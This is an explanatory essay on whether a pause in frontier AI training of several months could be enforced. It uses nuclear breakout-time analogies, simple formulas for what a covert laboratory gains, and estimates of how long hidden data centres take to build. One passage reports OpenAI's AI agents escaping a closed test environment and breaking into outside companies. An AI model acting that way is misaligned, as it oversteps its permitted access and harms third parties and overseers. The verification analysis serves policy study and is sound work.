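# Whether an AI development pause of several months is feasible, and how long a covert AI laboratory would take to set up

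## Proposals for a pause of several months

An AI development pause is an agreed or imposed halt to training AI models stronger than those that already exist. Safety research and permitted uses of existing models continue during it. People who favour a pause mostly want time to find out what the newest models can do, protect them from theft, and work out how to control their successors. The standard worry is that somebody would keep training in secret and get ahead. But a secret project needs chips, a building, electricity and staff before it can train anything, and the longer it takes to gather them, the longer a pause can last before cheating gives anyone an advantage.

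### What a pause would stop

Frontier training is the research and computing used to produce AI models that match or surpass the strongest existing ones. Only a handful of companies do it. The American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's company, and Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI are some months behind. In the first stage, pretraining, a model learns to predict vast amounts of text and other data, using tens of thousands of chips or more running together for weeks or months. Post-training then teaches the model to follow instructions and improves its performance on tasks by scoring its attempts. For both stages, researchers also run many smaller experiments to find out which changes are worth trying in a full-scale run.

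A pause that covered only the largest training runs would probably let most AI progress continue. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Anthropic mainly wanted time to secure its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions). Its other research continued during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, to estimate the delay's effect. The median result was that dangerous capabilities would arrive only two to three days later, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate.

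Both a pause and any attempt to evade it depend on compute. The word covers two related things, the computing capacity of AI chips and the number of calculations that a training run uses up. Engineers count the calculations in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Because data centres hold chips of several makes and generations, analysts convert a mixed stock into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same computing power. One H100, a chip that Nvidia brought out in 2022, can do roughly 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. Suppose a site has 100,000 H100e and keeps them usefully busy 40% of the time, a plausible figure for a large run. In 100 days it performs

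100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP.

The research group Epoch AI estimates that training OpenAI's GPT-4, the strongest public model of early 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The same site could repeat that training run in six days. A secret project would therefore need to be far larger to surpass the current frontier than to match an old model.

During a pause, companies would continue running existing models for their customers. This uses the same kind of chips as training, so someone would have to check that the companies were not also training models. Under an agreement with inspections, a declared site is a data centre or laboratory that its owner has reported to the inspectors. A covert laboratory, which some writers call a covert project, is an organisation that secretly continues frontier training during the pause. To look for one, inspectors would use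 sources such as chip records, satellite images and tips from insiders.

### Who stops, and for how long

A single company can pause whenever its managers decide to. OpenAI did so in the summer of 2026, after its AI agents escaped from a closed test environment and broke into at least two outside companies, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Such a pause needs no inspectors, but it can't last long, because American frontier companies are, in Amodei's words, "rarely more than a few months apart".

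One country could also stop all of its own companies by law, which would leave them with only foreign rivals to worry about. Lifland argues for something similar as a first step. The country would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, use the time to show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown such as Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal. If China turned out to be determined to race anyway, the country would resume development, as slowly as it could without losing.

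A pause by the United States and China together would cover nearly all frontier training. Dean Ball of OpenAI has suggested that such an arrangement seems to need only these two countries at the start, with others likely to follow. Covert laboratories matter most in this kind of pause, because a state that cheats on a treaty has the support of its own courts and police, whereas a company that cheats on a domestic pause has to hide from them.

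The length of a pause matters as much as who joins it. A pause can run for a fixed period or until somebody judges that a condition has been met. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a pause of the second kind. It proposed a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely, and strong public support. The statement gathered over 50,000 signatures, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Nobody can say when such a ban would end, so a state considering a secret project may reasonably assume it has years to benefit from it. Under a six-month pause, the state would know the deadline from the start. A short pause that governments keep renewing becomes more like an open-ended one, which gives a state more time to benefit from cheating.

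A pause of several months may also be too short to achieve what some supporters hope it will. Lifland expects that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown.

### From Asilomar to the 2026 proposals

The best-known precedent comes from biology. In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of gene-splicing experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The halt lasted seven months, and no breach came to light during that time. It ended in February 1975 with a conference at Asilomar in California, where researchers agreed to resume most of the work under safety rules graded by risk.

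Asilomar shows that rival scientists will sometimes stop work for several months because colleagues ask them to. It provides little evidence about enforcement, since a biologist who wanted to cheat needed only a bench and some enzymes and could have started the same week. The halt held because the professional community was small and the sums of money at stake were modest, and neither condition applies to frontier AI.

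In March 2023, a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling on all laboratories to pause the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signers wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major laboratory paused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April that the company was not then training a successor to GPT-4, though he did not present this as compliance, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. The letter contained no method for checking whether laboratories had stopped training, and hardly anyone had worked on one at the time.

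Three years later, the AI company Anthropic revived the idea. On June 4, 2026 it published *When AI Builds Itself*, a report on recursive self-improvement, the point at which AI systems design and train their own successors with little human input. By then, more than 80% of the company's code came from its model Claude. Anthropic argued that the world would benefit from having a way to "slow or temporarily pause" work at the frontier (quoted in Scientific American, *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*). It favoured an actual pause only if several well-funded laboratories at or near the frontier, in more than one country, agreed to "stop under the same conditions" (Fortune, 2026). It also promised research on the systems that a credible pause would require.

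Some readers doubted Anthropic's motive. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) pointed out that the company had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before its call for a pause. The listing may affect how hard Anthropic would push for one. Any competitor, whatever its motives, would want the same condition.

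On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading companies published a short open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". Its 1,224 signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, reprinted the text along with endorsements from OpenAI and Anthropic. He quoted a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that put the signers at 9.8% of Anthropic's employees, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. They included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. The request was narrower than the one of 2023, because the signers wanted only to be able to pause later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan (2026),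 in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause".

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) has since made the most specific proposal, outlining a US law with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. After training a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it during the wait to improve the capabilities of future models. Older models could still help with research, and people could still train new systems, so the law would slow AI development but fall well short of pausing it. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

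Lifland estimated that the wait would delay AI that can do all the work of a top AI researcher by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These figures are medians of wide distributions, and they rest on the generous assumption that the wait began in January 2027 and applied to every improvement in a model, however small. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which Lifland estimates would cause delays of about two and four weeks respectively if the company kept it up throughout. Häggström (2026) harshly criticized the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He had earlier compared AI development to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he likened Amodei's offer to slowing down to 85. *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid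 slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reports one group's analysis that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as a year before, which gives some reason to doubt voluntary restraint in general.

### Talks between the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China has publicly proposed a pause to the other, but their leaders have begun to discuss AI. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on November 19. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, expected them to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December. The September meeting produced a channel for handling AI-related incidents and a plan for a separate AI dialogue in November, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026). Before the Shenzhen meeting, US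 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides also expected to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026).

In Shenzhen the two presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The same week, the US Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. Trump told the summit that the United States opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI. Xi called for coordination on safety, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) noted that China's official account of their meeting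 describes no specific mechanism. An incident channel would be useful during a pause, since two governments that suspect each other of cheating need a way to ask each other about it, but agreeing to one falls far short of letting foreign inspectors into data centres.

### Political obstacles

The first obstacle to a pause is competition between firms. A company that stops training falls behind if its rival continues, and gives up a chance to pull ahead if its rival stops. Each therefore does better by continuing, even when both would prefer that both stopped. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Experts told Nolan that this is why the laboratories want neutral, government-backed rules, because somebody has to verify the slowdown and hold every company to it at once. The stakes extend beyond the companies, since roughly 40% of the US stock market is now tied to expectations about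 AI, according to Axios.

Antitrust law makes a private agreement harder still. Agreements among competitors to limit what they produce are suspect under American law, and a joint promise to delay better models closely resembles one, however good the reasons. Geoff Penington of OpenAI mentioned the problem when he signed the July letter. A pause ordered by Congress or a regulator would mostly avoid it, because the companies would be obeying a rule rather than making a deal.

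The current administration has shown little interest in giving such an order. In September 2026 it gathered technology executives at the White House for an accord on AI. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." In October 2025 David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, had accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", meaning that an established firm shapes the rules to keep out smaller ones. The charge has some force against costly testing and licensing requirements, which large companies can afford most easily. It applies less well to a short pause, because halting frontier development would hold back the leading companies and give the others time to catch up.

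The Internet Governance Project, a research group that studies internet policy, raises a more basic objection, that a moratorium works only if every government and every firm in the industry complies. It argues that the United States, China, Russia, India and others do not trust each other enough for that, and would not want foreign inspectors examining their most advanced systems. Each would have a strong incentive to defect, and even if monitors caught every violation, the complying governments could not force a large power to stop. The group argues that better verification would not solve this, because the hard part is getting rival states to commit to an institution at all.

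A pause of several months may be enforceable simply because a secret restart would take longer than the pause lasts. The incentive to cheat in secret depends on gaining something before the pause ends. Suppose a pause lasts six months and a covert laboratory needs nine to begin useful training. A government that ordered one on the first day would have paid for the site and risked exposure, but trained nothing by the time its rivals could openly resume at full scale. It would do better to wait. This argument weakens if the government began preparing before the pause, or if it can set up a working laboratory much faster than nine months. A short pause also would not make the United States and China trust each other, or stop a great power from withdrawing openly. The protection against open withdrawal is breakout time, the months a violator needs to get from what the agreement permits to a capability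 it is meant to prevent.

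## Breakout time and how to count the months

The term breakout time comes from nuclear arms control, and the 2015 deal over Iran's nuclear programme made it famous. To enrich uranium, a country spins it as a gas in centrifuges, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The same centrifuges can enrich uranium to the few percent that power stations use or the roughly 90% that bombs need. Iran already had the machines and the scientists, so the negotiators could not make a bomb impossible. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to breakout calculations, the realistic goal was to make building one a harder and less attractive choice.

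In April 2015 the White House's *Parameters for a Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* defined Iran's breakout timeline as the time it would need to "acquire enough fissile material for one weapon". American officials estimated that time at two to three months and wanted to keep it to at least a year for at least ten years. They achieved this by limiting Iran's centrifuges and uranium, since fewer machines working on less material would take longer to produce enough for a weapon. Iran would cut its installed centrifuges from about 19,000 to 6,104, all of the oldest type, and enrich with only 5,060 of them. It would also reduce its stock of low-enriched uranium from about 10,000 kg to 300 kg and enrich no further than 3.67%.

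This worked for a few years, but anyone relying on a breakout time has to keep recalculating it. US intelligence agencies concluded in January 2019 that the deal had extended Iran's breakout time from a few months to about a year, as the Arms Control Association (2021) recounts. By then the United States had withdrawn from the deal, and Iran soon began to exceed the limits. Breakout time was down to three or four months by December 2020 and to a week or less by November 2024, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that even with full compliance, breakout time would drop to about ten weeks starting in year 13, as the restrictions loosened.

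The one-year figure for Iran also covered only what it could do with the centrifuges that inspectors knew about. US intelligence thought Iran would more probably build a bomb at secret sites, which analysts call a "sneak-out". The negotiators dealt with that risk separately, through continuous surveillance of centrifuge-part production for 20 years and of uranium mills for 25. A covert AI laboratory is a sneak-out, because its owner has to build it in secret before using it. A comparable estimate for AI therefore has to include the months of construction.

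### Five intervals that are easy to confuse

| Interval | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
|---|---|---|
| Set-up time | somebody decides to build a covert laboratory | the laboratory does useful frontier training |
| Head start | set-up work begins, if that is before the pause | the pause begins or the set-up is complete, whichever comes first |
| Breakout time | a violator departs from what the agreement permits | it reaches a capability that the agreement is meant to prevent |
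| Catch-up time | the leader stops | a trailing developer reaches the leader's level |
| Response window | a violation begins | it is too late for a response to work |

Most mistakes about breakout time are about its endpoint. In June 2025 Donald Trump said that Iran was "very close" to having a nuclear weapon, three months after his director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told the Senate that Iran was not building one. According to FactCheck.org's *Trump, Gabbard Comments on Iran Nuclear Capability*, experts thought that Iran needed about a week to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and several months or more to turn the uranium into a weapon. Lillis and Cohen of CNN reported a US assessment of up to three years before Iran could build a weapon and deliver it to a target. These estimates are compatible because they have different endpoints. Even the Center for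 Arms Control and Non-Proliferation describes breakout time as the time it would take to build a weapon, although the term covers only the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one.

The end point is harder to define for AI. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, uses "breakout time" to mean the time an actor needs to carry out particular prohibited activities, and applies the term to making chips and building covert data centres. By that definition, a violator could break out by finishing a covert data centre, even though it might still be years away from a model that threatened anyone.

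The time needed to set up a covert AI laboratory includes obtaining chips, recruiting staff and hiding both, as well as construction. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, recommends that a state give four months' notice before it leaves an AI agreement, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre to date took about four months. That is a reasonable basis for a notice period, but Finke is considering a country outside the agreement that already owns its chips and is starting to build, so the figure does not cover the full set-up time of a covert laboratory. Construction alone could also take much longer, since the fastest planned schedule for a gigawatt-scale site is 12 months.

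A head start can never exceed the set-up time. Suppose a hidden site takes four months to set up, and a government starts work on it two years before a pause begins. The head start is four months. The other 20 months give the government no extra advantage under the pause, because frontier training is still legal before the pause and its rivals are doing it too.

When a leading AI developer pauses, a trailing developer usually takes longer to catch up than the number of months it is behind. The trailing developer advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up what the leader has already worked out, and once the leader stops, there is less and less left to pick up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower that is six months behind and needs 12 months to draw level with a halted leader. Both numbers are judgements taken from a worked example by the AI Futures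 Project. If they are roughly right, a leader that expected the follower to catch up in six months would resume training about six months earlier than it had to.

The response window can shrink without anyone breaking the agreement. In Gan's example, both countries comply but keep adding chips, so a follower that started cheating after a year would need only 8.6 months to catch up. Suppose inspectors had promised to find any violation within a year, which seemed good enough at the start. If they found this one after ten months, they would have kept their promise, but the follower would already have caught up.

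### Setting the threshold of a pause by breakout time

A proposal from September 2026, shortly before Trump and Xi met in Washington, would apply the method used for Iran to AI. Most plans for a pause freeze development at the current frontier, forbid some dangerous capability, or cap the chips that anyone may hold or use in one training run. This proposal would start from a length of time. Governments would set the permitted level low enough that a skilled, well-funded team would need at least two to three years to get from there to gravely dangerous AI, meaning systems that could take control from humans or help individuals carry out mass-casualty attacks.

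The author wanted two to three years mainly as a safety margin, because nobody can predict AI progress closely and slow-moving institutions would need at least one real year to notice a violation and react. Aiming for three years and getting one would be better than aiming for one and getting four months. The author conceded that the one-year minimum is somewhat arbitrary, and did not derive either figure from the chips or people a violator would need.

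Aiming for a breakout time of two to three years has drastic consequences. The author believed that the leading companies were one to two years from AI that could improve itself without human help, so freezing development at the existing frontier would miss the target. Governments could slow any violator down by limiting chips more tightly. They could also make violators start from weaker models by destroying the weights of the strongest ones, and the author's instinct was to destroy at least OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models. This resembles shrinking Iran's uranium stock, except that many people already have copies of the best open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

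The permitted level would also have to change over time. If somebody published a method that made training much more efficient, the body overseeing the pause might have to lower the limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify and enforce AI agreements, likewise says that compute thresholds have to fall as algorithms improve, because developers then need less compute to reach a dangerous capability.

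A breakout time of two to three years is longer than a pause of several months requires. If a violator would take a year to reach a dangerous capability and the pause ends after six months, the violator won't reach it during the pause. A target of two to three years makes sense for a pause with no fixed end.

### Where the uranium analogy breaks down

The proposal depends heavily on the claim that AI progress speeds up as it approaches dangerous capabilities. Getting from 80% to 100% of the way would take less time than getting from 60% to 80%, because each new model helps researchers build the next. Uranium enrichment is different, because a country with half the material for a bomb doesn't enrich the other half any faster.

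Gan's model illustrates how much the placement of the pause threshold could matter. It covers the progress from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and it assumes that research with the same compute is ten times as productive at the end as at the start. At full speed this progress takes 18 months, with 15 for the first half and three for the second. Solving the same equation for the proposal's percentages gives about five weeks from 60% to 80% and about three weeks from 80% to 100%. The model assumes this acceleration, so these figures are not evidence that it will happen. If it does, a violator working at full speed would be 18 months from the end when a pause began at the start of this range, but only three months from it when a pause began halfway through.

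However, uranium enrichment is less steady than the proposal suggests. Most of the work comes early, and uranium enriched to 60% is already "90% of the way there", in a phrase quoted by Good Morning America. By mid-2025 Iran had more than 400 kg of it. General Erik Kurilla, the head of US Central Command, told the Senate that Iran could turn this into enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb in about a week and for ten in three weeks. So breakout time also falls sharply near the end for uranium. This happens because little work remains, while with AI the work itself may also go faster.

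Judging by the nuclear record, I think the more serious difference is in measurement. An analyst who knows how many centrifuges and how much uranium a country has can calculate its breakout time to within weeks.

Any breakout time for AI is a forecast with wide error bars, because nobody can measure how far a model is from a dangerous capability or how much it will speed up work on its successor.

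### How much a secret laboratory gains

Simple accounting shows what a violator gets out of a pause of fixed length. Let L be the length of the pause, S the set-up time and H the head start, all in months. Let p be the pace of the covert laboratory as a fraction of the normal pace at the frontier. The laboratory trains for whatever part of the pause remains once it is ready, so

secret gain = p × (L − S + H),

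or zero if the result is negative. The answer is in months of normal frontier progress. The numbers below are purely illustrative. Four months is a short set-up time, equal to the fastest open construction of a data centre, and a later section takes up the estimates of covert pace.

| Pause (L) | Set-up time (S) | Head start (H) | Covert pace (p) | Secret gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 months | none | 0.1 | 0.2 months |
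| 6 months | 4 months | 4 months | 0.1 | 0.6 months |
| 24 months | 4 months | none | 0.1 | 2.0 months |
| 24 months | 4 months | 4 months | 0.1 | 2.4 months |

In a six-month pause, full preparation triples the gain, from about six days of normal progress to about 18. In a 24-month pause, it increases the gain by only a fifth, because the laboratory spends most of the pause training either way. Set-up time also matters more in a short pause. If it took eight months instead of four, an unprepared violator would gain nothing from the six-month pause but would still gain 1.6 months from the 24-month one. An error in the head start can matter more than everything else. Crediting the government in the earlier example with a head start of 24 months, when it had four, would give a gain of 2.6 months from a six-month pause, more than four times the right answer.

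Renewals count towards L, so a government that expects three renewals of a six-month pause is facing a 24-month one.

A violator that starts behind the frontier must first catch up. Finke puts China about seven months behind the United States. If a developer that far behind secretly made 0.6 months of progress during the pause, it would still end more than six months short of the level at which the leader had stopped. At a tenth of the normal pace, it would need 70 months of secret training to close the gap, though copying what the leader had published would shorten that. If the pause allows trailing developers to catch up to the frozen frontier, they can close the gap legally and then start any secret work from the frontier.

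The formula's weakest point is that it treats p as constant. If a covert laboratory's models also speed up its research, its pace rises over time and the formula understates how much it gains from a long pause. A month of normal progress may also matter much more at some points than at others. In Gan's model, three months at full speed cover the second half of the distance, so a gain of two months would be alarming there but would matter little at the start.

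### Whether a response can come in time

Even a violator that gains a lot can fail if others stop it soon enough. Let D be the time it takes to detect the laboratory, R the time it takes to respond, and B the time from the first useful training to a decisive capability. Counting from the first day of the pause, a response comes in time if

D + R < (S − H) + B.

The right-hand side is the remaining set-up time plus the time to a decisive capability. Suppose, again for illustration, that detection takes eight months, the response takes three, set-up takes four, and a decisive capability is three months of normal progress away. At a tenth of the normal pace, the laboratory needs 30 months of training, so the violation becomes decisive in month 34, long after the response arrives in month 11. At half the normal pace, training takes six months, so the violation becomes decisive in month 10, a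 month before the response arrives.

Nuclear inspectors have worked with a rule of this kind for decades. The IAEA, the UN's nuclear watchdog, defines conversion time in its safeguards glossary as the time needed to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. It estimates seven to ten days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months for the same materials in spent fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes an older version of the glossary, under which detection time should "correspond approximately to estimated conversion times". That leaves little time to respond, only as long as the state would need to move the material and assemble the device.

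The IAEA's estimates also assume that the state already has all the facilities for conversion and has tested them. For an AI pause, the equivalent would be to assume that every potential violator has a complete head start. This is cautious, but it can make an agreement look unworkable. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws lessons for AI from the history of nuclear verification, including the need to avoid worst-case thinking and planning. In a six-month pause, assuming the worst case raises the gain in the example only from 0.2 months to 0.6. In a long pause, it takes months off the estimated warning time, which inspectors may badly need.

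Detecting cheating takes longer than noticing something odd, because governments need evidence that convinces others. Krepon (2013), in *How Long an “Interim”?*, thought that a longer breakout time for Iran was valuable less for military action than for giving intelligence analysts time to piece together such evidence. Responding to cheating can also gain less time than hoped. After American and Israeli forces bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, US intelligence raised its estimate of the time to a bomb from three to six months to between nine months and a year, according to The News International's *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear programme*. The attack added perhaps half a year, but it also led to inspectors losing their view of the sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that by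 November 2026 Iran had still not let them return, nor let them into another enrichment plant that it had declared.

A short pause doesn't need most of this, because it ends before the violation matters. In the example with the faster laboratory, the violation becomes decisive in month 10, four months after a six-month pause ends and everyone resumes training. That would be true even if inspectors missed the laboratory completely. Gan's game-theoretic model of the response window includes this in its condition for a safe agreement by defining a country's exposure as the time it needs to detect and respond or the time left in the pause, whichever is shorter.

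A short pause still needs some inspection. A laboratory with a complete head start would reach the decisive capability in month 6, just as the pause ended, and large declared sites could keep training at nearly full speed if nobody checked them. But a 24-month pause would give the faster laboratory 14 months to use a decisive advantage while its rivals were still paused. Those rivals couldn't count on the pause ending in time, so they would have to find the laboratory and stop it.

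## Chips, buildings and electricity for a hidden training site

How long the physical work takes depends mostly on what a government already has. Projects built openly on empty land usually take a year and a half or more to get their first chips running. A large vacant building with a good power supply can become a training site in four to eight months, if the chips are ready. A data centre already full of AI chips can change its use within weeks.

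### How big the site has to be

How long a training run takes depends on the number of chips. If 100,000 H100s are usefully busy 40% of the time, as in the earlier example, they perform about 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days, or roughly 10^26 a month. Half as many chips would take twice as long to do the same amount of computation.

In September 2024 the largest site in the world had 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI found that the record for a single site has since doubled about every seven months. Frontier developers seldom disclose how much compute they used to train their newest models, so the size of their sites is the best available guide. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* puts the capacity of the largest known site at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (H100e). If all of that capacity were used for one training run for 90 days, again at 40% utilization, it would perform about 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP, eleven times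 as much as the 100,000-H100 site. Actual runs there are probably smaller, because the site's owner, SpaceX, shares the chips with Anthropic and the software company Cursor.

| Chips (H100e) | Power if all are H100s | FLOP in 90 days | Time to reach 3.5 × 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3 × 10^25 | 27 years |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 3 × 10^26 | 2.7 years |
| 300,000 | 390 MW | 9 × 10^26 | 11 months |
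| 1,110,000 | 1,440 MW | 3.5 × 10^27 | 3 months |

A covert laboratory with 100,000 H100s couldn't repeat the largest run that a developer working openly could attempt, even if the pause lasted two years. It could still do useful work, because post-training and small experiments improve models with much less compute. If the laboratory already had the weights of a strong model, it would not have to pretrain one.

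The power column scales up a figure of about 130 MW for 100,000 H100s, roughly the average demand of 100,000 American homes, from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, a similar record of an older site in Memphis, estimates that the first 100,000 chips there required 139 MW for the computing equipment alone, at a capital cost of $5.3 billion.

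### The longest chain of work

To set up a cluster, somebody has to get the chips, find a site, arrange electricity from the grid or from generators, install cooling, put in the racks, connect them into a network and track down the faults. Different crews can work on the chips, the electricity and the building at the same time. The racks can go in only when the building is ready for them, and nobody can test the network until the racks have power. So, roughly,

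physical set-up time = the longest of (chips, electricity, building with cooling) + installation + fault-finding.

If the chips take twelve months to collect and the building takes four, finishing the building in two months would save no time. An owner can start training earlier on part of the cluster, but training on a small part is slow.

Commercial builders usually take delivery of the chips last, because chips are the most expensive part of a data centre and earn nothing while idle, according to *The Compute Coalition*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment think tank (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026). A covert laboratory has less control over its deliveries, so it would probably have to collect many of its chips first and leave them idle while the rest arrived.

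Installation can be very fast. Training at the first Colossus cluster began 19 days after the first rack arrived, according to NVIDIA (2024), which supplied the chips and the network. When Epoch AI dates other American sites from satellite images, it assumes 150 days between a finished roof and first operation. That period includes fitting out the interior as well as installing racks and connecting the network, and it is longer if the cooling or power is late.

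Fault-finding continues after training starts. In a large run, thousands of chips work in step, so one bad chip or cable can halt all of them. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours (cited in Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026, *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*). At the same failure rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Meta still finished its run, but a site needs technicians on hand to clean connectors and swap parts, and software that restarts the run quickly from a saved copy.

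Using Chinese chips would probably make this stage longer. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes their software as bug-prone, unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips where they can get them.

### Starting from an empty field

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a new 100 MW data centre in the United States takes about 24 months from its announcement, or from the start of construction, to first operation. That is the average of 18 months for a site with its own generators and 30 months for one that waits for a grid connection. Their estimates for other countries are 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures exclude the search for land and the early permits, and the researchers assume that a site needs another year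 after first operation to reach its full 100 MW.

The American figures rest partly on judgement. The average times in Epoch AI's data were 13 months with on-site power and 25 months with grid power. Phillips-Robins and colleagues lengthened both because the queues for grid connections have grown and the data may over-represent unusually fast projects. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reported that the very large American sites Epoch AI follows take from just over a year to about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation.

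Getting electricity usually takes the longest. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) gives 18 to 24 months to build the shell in most American markets, but a national average of four years to get power. Texas connects projects to its grid in two to three years, while five to seven years is typical elsewhere in the country. Some of this waiting happens before a developer announces anything, which may be why the study's figure for a grid-powered site is only 30 months.

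A builder can avoid waiting for a grid connection by generating its own electricity, but the most efficient large gas turbines have lead times of up to seven years, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. The developer of OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, bought smaller turbines derived from jet engines instead. Texas approved the site's power plant six days after the application, and the first phase, with 147 MW, had power after 13 months.

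Most discussions of a covert laboratory focus on China, which the Carnegie study doesn't cover. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows one large Chinese site, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei began clearing land in October 2023. The first building was running 20 months later with about 19,000 H100e, and the site reached 81,000 after 34 months. Huawei may have been waiting for chips, so a government in a hurry might build faster. But individual buildings there have taken about two years on average from the start of the shell to nearly full operation, which is much longer than a six-month pause.

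### Converting an existing building

The best-known fast case is Colossus, which xAI built in Memphis in 2024 inside the shell of an old Electrolux factory. The *S-1/A*, a stock-market filing by SpaceX, which now owns xAI, puts the time to bring the first cluster online at 122 days, compared with about two years for a new 100 MW site. This four-month record is for converting an existing building, although *xAI's Colossus 2* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) describes the cluster as erected "from scratch".

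The exact time depends on which event counts as the start. Epoch AI saw the first work on the site, a new road, on April 24, 2024. About 25,000 H100e were running by August 11 and 100,000 by September 2, 131 days after the road appeared. Fortune (2024) reported that xAI had selected the site only in June, and counting from then gives three months or less. These counts almost certainly leave out the time xAI spent ordering 100,000 chips.

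If installation took only 19 days, most of the 122 days went to preparing the building, cooling and electricity. Mobile generators arrived in June, according to Cleanview, an energy research firm, and xAI ran gas turbines before it had formal air permits. In March 2025, six months after the first cluster started, workers were still connecting the site's second substation. Getting full grid power was the slowest step, and xAI was fast largely because it didn't wait for it. A builder without spare generators couldn't have done the same.

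A company's own count of construction time can be misleading. SpaceX says the first cluster of Colossus 2, which used an existing building, took 91 days. Epoch AI dates the first land clearing at the site to February 28, 2025 and the startup of the first cluster to about October 19, nearly eight months later, so the 91 days must have begun well into the project. The longer count is more useful for judging a pause, because a violator that started on the first day of the pause would have to do the early work too.

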